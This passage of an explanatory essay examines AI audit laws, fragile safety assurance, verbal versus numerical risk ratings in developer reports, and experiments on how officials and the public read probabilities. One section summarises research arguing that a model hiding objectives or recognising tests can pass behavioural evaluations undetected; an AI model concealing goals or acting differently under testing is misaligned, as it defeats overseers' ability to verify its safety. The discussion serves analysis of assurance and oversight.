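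The audit's legal weight is limited too. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't cover the audit's findings, so courts will have to decide how much a good or bad result matters. The bill tracker LegiPlex describes an earlier version of the bill that would have given developers of certified systems a legal presumption of reasonable care.

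The difference would matter to households suing the grid company after a storm that its model left out. With the presumption, the company would start the case with an advantage because a certifier had approved its proof, even though the proof didn't cover the storm. Under the enacted text, the households can argue that the auditor examined the wrong thing.

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has an equivalent duty. The Illinois Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit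 requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, adds that the auditor must have access to unredacted material and may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee.

The auditor uses these serious powers to answer a narrow question. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor's report must address whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

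A grid company could pass such an audit by carrying out every test in its framework. If the framework didn't mention storms, the company could pass even with an overall blackout risk of one in 2,000 per year. A newspaper could then accurately report that independent auditors had found the company compliant with an AI safety law, and many readers would take this as a finding about the risk and be falsely assured, even without a number.

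### Claims that nobody outside can check

Even a diligent auditor may be unable to verify a developer's claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile assurance" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it or if it rests on the wrong kind of evidence. Such a claim may still be true. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objectives. They argue that behavioural tests alone can't establish this, because a model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

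They applied this idea to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, judging how much access to a model the evidence each one accepts would require. Their scale starts with seeing only the model's outputs, moves up through reading documents about it and inspecting some of its internal workings to full access to the model and its training data, and ends with inspection by a state. They compared the required access with what evaluators such as the UK AI Security Institute routinely get. They rated an entry green if evaluators already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could supply it, and red if evaluators don't have it at scale. Sixteen of the 21 entries were amber and three were red. Singapore's AI Verify testing scheme was part green and part amber, and a UN resolution was not given a colour.

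The inventory gives a useful overview of the problem but is weak as a measurement. It comes from a position paper, and Seth and Sankarapu coded the entries themselves. They checked only four against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They report that their main finding holds if five disputed amber entries change colour, but other coders might dispute different entries.

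SB 53 was one of the four they checked, but its entry still has problems. They write that the law has no civil penalties, but the legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces includes one, enforced by the Attorney General. They also give SB 53 the same access code as the EU AI Act's article on systemic risk, yet colour SB 53 red and the EU article amber. They justify the red by saying that nobody can use outputs and documents to verify that hidden objectives are absent. But SB 53 only requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries, which is much less demanding than proving that absence.

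The point about concealment doesn't depend on the colours, and it applies to numbers as much as to words. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests, sees no deception and reports with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. If the model can recognise tests, that figure is no better than "very low" as support for a claim about its behaviour in the real world.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supplement such tests with evidence from inside the model. One requirement they propose is that a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, score at least 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They acknowledge that people might mistake reproducing the probe's result for verifying that the model is safe, so this score could also give false assurance.

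### "Very low", "low" and "Critical"

Anthropic publishes safety reports, called system cards, with its models. In them, it uses words to rate the risk from misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. It rated this risk "very low" in the card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and "low" in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026).

The two ratings are comparable only if they cover the same harms, uses and safeguards. If they do, the change is bad news, but it is hard to tell what caused it. The new model might be more dangerous, or it might be equally dangerous but harder to assess, leaving Anthropic less sure of its argument. The staff might also have become stricter about when to write "very low". A regulator would ask for better safeguards in the first case, better tests in the second and nothing in the third.

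The words don't show the size of the change either, and readers disagree about what such words mean. Suppose "very low" meant a probability below 0.1% and "low" meant 0.1% to 1%. The rating would change from "very low" to "low" if the probability rose from 0.09% to 0.11%, or if it rose 10,000-fold, from 0.0001% to 1%.

A downgrade still probably reflects a real loss of confidence, because a company has little commercial reason to rate a newer product worse than an older one. If Anthropic had given figures, such as 0.1% and then 0.3%, readers would also know how much its opinion had changed, though not why.

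OpenAI's recent statements on cybersecurity describe capability rather than risk. In August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level.

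"Cannot rule out" is compatible with a probability of 2% or 90%, so outsiders could not tell from the September announcement how likely the danger was. The phrase was still precise enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, without waiting for a probability estimate. Knowing that a danger is still possible may be enough to make a careful decision.

OpenAI's "Critical" label describes what Astra could do, not the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI began to release the model two days after giving it that label, with restrictions on its most powerful cyber functions, and the risk to the public also depends on how well those restrictions work. Anthropic's "low" describes risk, so comparing the two labels doesn't show that Astra is the more dangerous model.

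### The case for numerical thresholds

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argued early for quantifying acceptable risk. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a model's developer must act, and a risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues argued that developers need risk thresholds to justify where they set capability thresholds, but they considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

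The EU's tiers follow the same pattern, except that the Code of Practice makes numerical risk estimates optional and lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer can therefore set a capability threshold without showing how much risk models below it pose.

The French non-profit SaferAI has been trying to produce better risk estimates, which would strengthen the case for using numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), its report, presents nine models of cyberattacks, each of which breaks an attack into steps. Human experts, and language models acting as experts, estimated how an AI system with a given benchmark score would affect the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A simulation then combined these estimates and their uncertainties.

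A critic can dispute the success rate without rejecting the rest, but disagreements about the individual quantities multiply together. If two experts differed by a factor of three on each of the four quantities, always in the same direction, their final estimates would differ by a factor of 81. One estimate could easily meet a threshold that the other failed.

Some people who distrust the AI industry also argue for quantifying risk, but for a different reason. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have weakened safety standards that engineers established in the nuclear age. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that, in a democracy, technical experts should calculate risks and society should decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about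 one death per 10,000 people per year and a design target of one per 100 million.

The passage quoted from Starr also gives the design target as 0.1 deaths per million people per year. One per 100 million is 0.01 per million, so one of the two figures is wrong by a factor of ten. A reader can find this mistake with one line of arithmetic, which would not be possible if the limit were given only as "low" and the target as "very low".

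Khlaaf and Myers West object to vague AI thresholds, not to numerical ones. They criticise developers for promising that models will "not cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining catastrophe or giving a quantitative limit. They also criticise Google DeepMind's framework for treating a safety case as a way to produce a target. In established practice, the acceptable risk is set first, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. A developer that chooses both the target and the evidence can adjust either one to fit the other. The EU Code and SB 53 both let the developer choose both, although outsiders can at least read or inspect its choices.

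They cite safety integrity levels as a model of good practice. Engineers use these levels to grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. A system at level 1 fails 1–10% of the time, and one at level 3 fails 0.01–0.1% of the time. The backup in the grid example cut the chance of a blackout after a failed assumption from 5% to 0.5%, so it would only just reach level 1. One that only just reached level 3 would cut that chance to 0.005%. The overall risk would then fall to about 1.5 in a million per year, well within a limit of one in 100,000, provided the backup didn't share the mistaken assumption.

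That calculation works because the backup has one job in one kind of system. Khlaaf and Myers West insist that safety depends on how a system is used, and that nobody can assess it "in general". This is a problem for their criticism of frontier developers, who release models for millions of uses. Numerical limits would be easiest to apply to specific products such as a grid controller, but the EU Code and SB 53 apply to general-purpose models.

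## Experiments on how people respond to numerical risk claims

If a regulator required a figure for the grid controller, officials might trust it more than a description in words. Critics of numbers often assume this, but few people have tested it. The best test comes from national security, where analysts also describe risks to people who can't check them, and where some agencies avoid numbers. In a 2015 memo, the US Defense Intelligence Agency told staff that it "does not condone" the use of percentages for likelihood. A 2007 US intelligence estimate said that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

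### Words or percentages for a hostage rescue

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this worry the "illusions of rigor" thesis. They drew three predictions from it about decision-makers who receive numbers instead of words. The numbers might make them more willing to approve a risky action, or might make good options look better to them and bad ones look worse. The numbers might also make them less willing to wait for more information. This last prediction is closest to the danger in AI regulation, where an official might read "one in a million" and then cut back on inspections.

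The team recruited 407 officials from two advanced military education programmes and 3,017 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of the officials were US officers at about the rank of colonel. The others were foreign officers and civilians from bodies such as the State Department and the intelligence agencies.

In the first experiment, participants read fictional proposals to rescue hostages, carry out a drone strike or help local forces fight an insurgency. Each participant saw the probabilities either as words or as percentages, assigned at random. They then rated their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

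In the hostage story, analysts have traced three American aid workers to a compound in Syria. One group read that the hostages were "likely" to be there and that, if so, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. The other group read these chances as 65% and 80%. The percentage version also gave a 50% chance that US soldiers would be hurt or killed, a 35% chance that civilians would be, and a 95% chance that the captors would kill the hostages if the raid failed. Both groups read a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Each story also had more optimistic and more pessimistic versions.

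| Participants | What they read | Change in support when percentages replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All three proposals | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 199 other officials | The middle version of the hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online respondents | All three proposals | −0.45 |

Percentages did not raise average support in any of the three samples. Among the 199 officials who read only the hostage story, support averaged 4.52 with percentages and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting averaged 4.11 with percentages and 3.14 with words. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. With percentages, support did not rise in the optimistic versions and fell furthest in the middle ones, so percentages did not make people react more strongly in both directions.

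The result for the main sample of officials is weaker. Across all three proposals, numbers made no significant difference to their support. Support changed significantly in only one of the nine combinations of story and version, the middle version of the hostage story, where it fell by 0.92 points. Nine independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time. The effect is probably real, because the 199 other officials reacted in nearly the same way to that version, but the evidence that numbers make officials more cautious about acting comes from one story.

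The main sample still counts against the illusions of rigor thesis. An average increase in support of more than about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale would be hard to reconcile with the data, based on a calculation from the reported significance test.

### Why the numbers made people cautious

Percentages may have made the weakness of the rescue plan easier to see, because a reader can multiply 65% by 80% and find that the mission has only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home. Readers can't do this calculation with "likely" and "very likely", which sound more promising than 52%. Friedman and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether the extra caution came from more careful thought about risk or from a reluctance to act on numerical judgements.

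Another possibility is that the two groups imagined different missions. The researchers translated the words into numbers by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into seven equal bands and using a figure near the middle of each, so "unlikely" became 35%. They cite an earlier review of how people use such phrases, which puts "unlikely" at about 16%. Someone who read that civilian casualties were "unlikely" may therefore have pictured less than half the risk stated to the other group. The review's figures for "likely" and "very likely" were also slightly more favourable to the mission, at 69% and 85%.

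This matters for the illusions of rigor thesis because the percentages might have given the analysts' opinions undue authority while also describing a worse mission than the words did, and the second effect could have hidden the first. A cleaner experiment would first ask readers what percentage each word means to them, then use those percentages for the group that sees numbers. But if the words did make the mission sound safer than the analysts meant, that is a reason to distrust words.

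The experiment also measured caution rather than good judgement. Friedman and colleagues point out that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right. To show that numbers reduced overtrust, they would have needed to know how much support each proposal deserved.

### Overconfidence in the people who write the numbers

In the team's second experiment, the 208 officials and 1,561 online respondents estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Most questions had a factual answer, and a few were forecasts. The team again randomly assigned people to answer in percentages or choose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

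The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and unjustified certainty raises the score sharply. If a statement is false, a person who gave it 95% scores 0.90, while one who gave it 80% scores 0.64. If the statement is true, the 95% answer is better by less than 0.04.

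The researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven bands as the words and gave every answer in a band the same value, so that the finer scale of the percentages would not affect the scores. People who used percentages still scored worse, by 14% among the officials and 11% online. They had chosen extreme answers more often. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the words. The gap in scores disappeared once the analysis accounted for this difference.

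The problem was concentrated among the weakest performers. In the better half of each sample, people who used percentages were about as accurate as people who used words. The gap also depends on what the researchers assumed the words to mean. When they used the typical meanings from the earlier review, the gap shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for online participants.

These results suggest that overconfidence may affect a quantified guarantee before any official reads it. The rewritten grid filing relies on outside reviewers who put the chance of a failed assumption at 1%. If they were overconfident and the right figure was 5%, the overall risk would be about one in 400 per year instead of one in 2,000, and the company's proof would not protect against that error.

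### Two minutes of training

Friedman (2025) studied overconfidence on a much larger scale in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries made 63,130 estimates, mostly about factual questions. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" to everything.

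Participants did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their excess certainty cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

The officials who answered in set phrases instead of percentages were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time, while statements to which other officials assigned 95% were false 38% of the time. This difference is smaller than the 2017 experiment might suggest, although the two groups did not all answer the same questions. An agency that switched from percentages to words would still have badly overconfident staff, and would find it harder to measure their overconfidence.

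Friedman also tested a way to reduce overconfidence. Before the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short explanation that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph showing by how much. Their Brier scores (lower is better) averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not read it, and nearly all the improvement came from being less certain. That is a good result for an average of two minutes' reading, but the trained group still did worse than if they had answered "50%" to every question. The officials took the survey straight after reading the explanation, so the study did not measure how long the benefit lasts.

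Reviewers of a safety guarantee might be in a better position than these officials, who gave quick, intuitive answers to a survey. Friedman notes that Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found too little confidence rather than too much. A reviewer who spent a month on the grid model would be working more like those analysts than like the survey respondents.

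The training would also need to change for rare events. Friedman advises officials who think something is unlikely to treat its chance as closer to 40% than to 10%. This makes sense for survey statements that are often true, but it would be bad advice for a reviewer who puts the chance that a proof's assumptions fail at 1%. She would need to know whether past estimates of 1% should have been 3% or 10%. Finding out would require collecting hundreds of similar reviews and recording which assumptions failed.

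### Precise figures as a sign of confidence

Other experiments give more support to the critics of numbers. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) ran two experiments on how people react to precise and rounded figures, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*. In one, volunteers saw other people's supposed answers to geography questions. They judged the people who gave more digits, such as "20.85 miles" instead of "21 miles", to be more confident.

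The other experiment was a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which players guess what products cost. Audience members suggested prices, some round, like $60, and some precise, like $63. Players chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds, and they preferred the ones who had given precise figures. The game had 163 paid players, according to *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* in InvestmentNews.

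That preference could be reasonable, since people who know a price can usually state it more exactly, but anyone can add digits without knowing more. Both experiments compared one number with another, so they don't show that readers trust numbers more than words. Friedman and colleagues used round percentages, and "one in a million" is also round. If the preference for precise numbers carries over to safety claims, it would favour a company that filed "8.73 × 10⁻⁷" over one that filed "at most one in a million", although the extra digits are no evidence that the grid model is right.

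Precision seems to stop influencing people's judgements once they have reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or honesty, as Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report from their earlier work. A regulator who knows that the grid company profits from approval has reason to doubt the company's figure, but members of the public who hear it from the regulator may not.

Readers also differ in how they interpret confidence. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* gave participants a short test of whether they stop to question their first answer. Low scorers took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the context suggested that certainty was possible. A mathematical proof seems likely to suggest that it is. A thoughtful official who would distrust a consultant's claim of near-certainty might therefore accept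 the same claim when a theorem supports it, and overlook that the certainty extends only to what follows from the assumptions.

### Stated accuracy before and after experience

A number can also influence how far people rely on an AI system. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online participants to predict, for 40 speed dates, whether one person would want to see the other again. Participants read about both people and made a guess, then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer.

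Some participants received no information about the model's accuracy. Others learned that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. These claims were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies. The researchers chose dates for which all four models made identical predictions, so any difference in reliance came from the stated number.

Before getting any feedback, people followed the model more often if its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than if it was lower or missing. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right on 80% of the dates so far. After that, the stated accuracy still mattered, but it explained only about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. Paying people ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

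A second experiment, with 757 people, varied the model's performance on the dates. When the model was right only 55% of the time, people stopped giving significant weight to whether its stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. The stated figure still influenced them when the model was right every time. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between stated accuracies, 50% and 90%, and found that the stated figure still affected people's reliance on the model after they had seen it do badly.

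For most products this is encouraging, because experience at least partly corrects a misleading number. But experience doesn't correct a guarantee against a rare disaster. A grid controller with a true risk of one major blackout in 2,000 years would have about a 99.5% chance of running for ten years without one. If it did, officials would see the same record as for a controller with a risk of one in a million per year. In the most similar experiment, the model was always right, and the stated figure continued to influence people.

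Yin and colleagues did not give anyone a verbal claim such as "highly accurate", so their results can't show whether numbers create more reliance than words. It also isn't irrational to rely more on a system with a better test record. The people who were told 95% had true information about the earlier data. Their mistake, if they made one, was to expect similar performance on the new dates, much as an official might expect a proof about a model of a grid to hold for the real grid.

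### Labels that raise trust without a number

A safety claim without a number can also make people too confident. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, studied a Swiss label that organisations can earn by passing an audit. The audit's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The reliability criteria include keeping the service running, but the label gives no measure of how often the AI is right.

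The team surveyed 302 Swiss residents, chosen to match the population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses.

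The survey's design may have caused part of the increase. The same people gave both ratings, and no comparison group rated the AI twice without a label. Between the two ratings, participants answered questions about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for.

Still, some people seem to have drawn a broader conclusion than the audit supports. Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, yet average trust rose. In separate interviews, only two of 12 people understood the "fair user interaction" criterion as its designers intended. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust", and one suggested adding a requirement that the AI had been right 99% of the time.

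In three studies, *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) found that a simple certification label raised people's trust in AI and their intention to use it, and that a label listing principles of trustworthy AI raised that intention further. People who had seen labelled systems also trusted unlabelled ones less. If the same is true of safety guarantees, a developer who declined to file a weak proof might look less safe than a competitor who filed one.

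Dantas and colleagues warned that a certificate for one specification might lead people to expect safety in general, but they cited no experiment. Scharowski and colleagues came closer to testing this. They found that a label increased people's reported trust in AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, even though the label is awarded without testing diagnoses. This doesn't prove overtrust, because some participants may have been worried mainly about privacy, which the label covers. But it suggests that replacing a number with a verbal seal of approval wouldn't remove the danger of false assurance.

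### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

The grid company might resist the rewritten guarantee because it fears that people will trust it less if it admits doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) studied this concern for facts and figures, and found that expressing uncertainty in words lowered people's trust in the figures but not in their source.

A newer study, with researchers from Cambridge, Otago, Groningen and Berlin, compared ways of communicating uncertainty about a statistic. According to Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, people found a statistic slightly less trustworthy when it came with numerical uncertainty, but trusted its source just as much. When the researchers said only that the true figure could be higher or lower, people trusted the source less. The team recommends expressing uncertainty in numbers where possible.

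The two studies had different results on whether expressing uncertainty in words reduces trust in the source, perhaps because they worded it differently. Neither gives evidence that an organisation loses much trust by publishing a numerical range. A small loss of trust in the figure itself is also no reason to hide the uncertainty, since people should trust an uncertain figure less than a certain one.

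The company, however, is in a harder position than a statistics office, which can add a range without changing its central estimate. The rewritten filing replaces "one in a million" with "about one in 2,000", which makes the controller look 500 times more dangerous. The company could expect to lose some support for that reason alone, and these studies do not show how much.

### From 65% to one in a million

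None of the experiments described here showed people a formal proof or a probability anywhere near one in a million. The hostage story is the closest match to an official reading a safety claim, but it used figures such as 65%, which plainly leaves a 35% chance of finding an empty compound. That visible doubt may be why the percentages made people want more information. "One in a million" leaves almost no visible doubt, so an official who takes numbers just as seriously could be less inclined to investigate.

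The warnings also differed. Everyone who read the hostage story was told that the estimates were subjective, whereas a company with a proof would present its bound as mathematically established and put any guesses in an annex. Friedman and colleagues therefore provide good evidence against the general claim that numbers make officials reckless, but only weak evidence about how officials would respond to a tiny number backed by a theorem.

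Officials would also use the two kinds of number differently. In the hostage experiment, they weighed several probabilities against one another and gave an opinion. A regulator with a legal limit of one in 100,000 would compare a single figure with that limit, and might feel that the result settled the decision. The experiment can't show how strong that feeling would be, because its participants had no limit to apply.

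This question would not be hard to test experimentally. Researchers could give officials a description of the grid controller and randomly vary how they state the risk: "very unlikely", "at most one in a million", the same bound with a proof, or the bound with both the proof and the reviewers' estimate of remaining doubt. They would also need to vary the quality of the evidence, giving some officials a well-tested grid model and others a model that relied on a guess about storms. Each official would then decide how many inspections to fund.

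The researchers would check whether officials ordered more inspections when the evidence was poor. If officials who read "very unlikely" ordered more but those who saw the proof did not, the proof would have created false assurance. If neither group ordered more, regulators would gain little by banning numbers and would do better to put the guess about storms on the first page of the filing.

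## Studies of risk stated in words

The grid company could drop figures and tell the regulator that a major blackout is "very unlikely". Critics of such wording say that people who agree on a phrase may mean very different things by it, and that its author is hard to prove wrong afterwards. Researchers have studied both claims, mostly in intelligence analysis and climate science.

### Agreeing on a phrase

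In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalled answering that his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

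The planner might have misread some jargon. That is a less likely explanation for the board's answers, because its members had worked over the text together and this was the office's 29th estimate. Kent was recalling one phrase more than a decade later, but a survey supports his account. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark reported general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and some equivalents, and much disagreement about other expressions.

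A similar misunderstanding preceded the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the advice expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. A figure of 30% might not have stopped the invasion, but Kennedy could hardly have mistaken it for good odds.

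Kent wanted analysts to use a short list of phrases with fixed meanings. He first tried to assign odds to 11 phrases, then decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and cut the list to five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. The list had gaps, so an analyst who thought something had a 15% chance had no phrase for it. Some colleagues laughed at the idea, and others argued that it gave language a bogus precision. A later CIA preface to the essay says that Kent's efforts to quantify such judgements "did not prevail".

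### How readers interpret the climate panel's terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, later adopted a list of this kind. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" means above 66%, "unlikely" means below 33% and "very unlikely" means below 10%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por tested whether readers understand these terms as the panel intends. They showed 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report to each of 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

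One group saw only the sentences. Another could also click a button at any time to open the panel's table of definitions. Two further groups saw a numerical range beside the term in each sentence, and one of these groups saw ranges narrower than the official ones.

| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate without a range in the sentence | Median estimate with a range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
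| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences did not include the official ranges, 53% of readers' best estimates fell outside them. A quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%, and the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" as for "very unlikely". The table of definitions helped little. Of the readers who could open it, only 6% gave lowest and highest values for "very likely" that were both within the official range.

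Putting numerical ranges in the sentences reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the official meaning, but only to 41%. The median reader who saw "very unlikely" next to a range that stopped at 10% still took the phrase to mean 17%.

Some of these readers may have struggled with the sentences rather than the terms. The researchers rewrote four of the panel's sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and three of the rewritten sentences contain double negatives. One says it is very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" would give a high number. However, the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term, so the double negatives probably don't explain the whole result.

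The main finding also held outside Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people who had the panel's table interpreted its terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Placing the ranges beside the terms brought estimates closer to the official meanings and made them more alike across languages.

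These errors could make verbal safety claims cause too little trust instead of too much, which complicates the case against such claims. If people interpret "very unlikely" as 17% or 33%, they will think a system is more dangerous than its developer meant to say. An official who believed that a blackout had a 17% chance would probably order more inspections, even though the company had not claimed that the risk was that high.

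The panel's list is also too coarse for the probabilities that matter for the grid. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. The company's proven bound of one in a million and the reviewers' overall estimate of one in 2,000 would both get that label, so a regulator with a legal limit of one in 100,000 could not tell from the label whether the controller met it.

### Word lists based on usage

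Readers may misunderstand official lists because committees chose the numbers without checking how people use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues based their lists on how people use the words. They asked people in the US what each of the climate panel's four terms meant to them, and set the boundary between two terms where people's preferred term changed. On their better list, "very unlikely" ran from 0 to 15%, "unlikely" from 15 to 40%, "likely" from 40 to 75% and "very likely" from 75 to 100%.

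They then checked how often British and Australian readers' estimates for the climate sentences fell within each list's ranges. The panel's list matched about a quarter of the estimates, even though the readers had access to it. The lists based on usage matched between 40% and 50%, though the paper's text and results table give slightly different figures.

In a second study, the team asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well various percentages fitted eight phrases, and used the answers to build another list, which they tested on 27 British analysts. The new list matched the British analysts' understanding 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the official British list and 53% for the American one. The two official lists gave different ranges for every phrase. For example, "very likely" meant 75–85% on the British list and 80–95% on the American one, so the two allies could interpret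 the same report differently.

The new lists had an advantage in these tests, because a wider range includes more answers whether or not it communicates better. "Very likely" covers 10 percentage points on the climate panel's list and 25 on the usage-based list. A developer who adopted the usage-based list could also honestly call a 35% chance of serious harm "unlikely" and a 14% chance "very unlikely".

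Publishing a good list of probability terms doesn't ensure that experts will use it. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts expressed uncertainty in many ways, and sometimes used official phrases differently from the official advice. The 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election came with a scale of 14 probability terms, but according to Friedman and colleagues, its key judgements contained none of them and instead used phrases such as "high confidence".

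### Changing what a word meant

Someone who uses a vague word can also protect themselves through elastic redefinition, which means reinterpreting the word after the event to fit what happened. If a major blackout followed the company's claim that one was "very unlikely", its lawyers could say the phrase had always meant "no more than one in ten, in a year with normal weather". It would be much harder to reinterpret "at most one in a million" this way.

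Piercey (2009), in *Motivated reasoning and verbal vs. numerical probability assessment*, tested this idea in accounting, where people often have a reason to prefer one conclusion. An accountant whose client faces a lawsuit, for instance, might want to report that the client will probably not lose. Piercey predicted that people would feel free to make optimistic assessments in words, because they could later claim that a phrase such as "somewhat possible" had meant something different. In his experiment, verbal assessments were more biased than numerical ones, yet people considered them easier to justify.

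This is evidence about how people make and excuse assessments. It doesn't establish that a court or regulator would accept the excuse, so the lawyers in the blackout example might still lose.

In a newer study, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) found that people choose words deliberately when they have something to gain. In their experiment, 500 "senders" knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box and described it to 500 "receivers", who had to guess it. Some senders earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high, and others if it was low. Half of the senders could choose between giving a percentage and using a phrase such as "it is probable".

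When the senders were paid for accuracy, 14% preferred words, and the share was 25 percentage points higher when they were paid for persuasion. In a second experiment, academic researchers described a paper's result to government policymakers. When the researchers had a reason to be accurate, 13% preferred words, and the share was 29 percentage points higher when they had a reason to make the effect sound large.

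Thaler and colleagues attribute this to people's dislike of lying. Even senders who gained from misleading their partners exaggerated their numbers by no more than three points 76% of the time. If the true chance was 57%, writing "66%" would be a lie, but "it is probable" could pass as true while having much the same effect. The senders who preferred words slanted their words more than their numbers.

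The tactic raised policymakers' estimates of the effect, which were 22% higher when the researcher had a reason to exaggerate. In the red-ball experiment, receivers who knew what their senders stood to gain still didn't discount the messages enough. This result suggests that knowing the grid company profits from approval may not be enough to protect a regulator.

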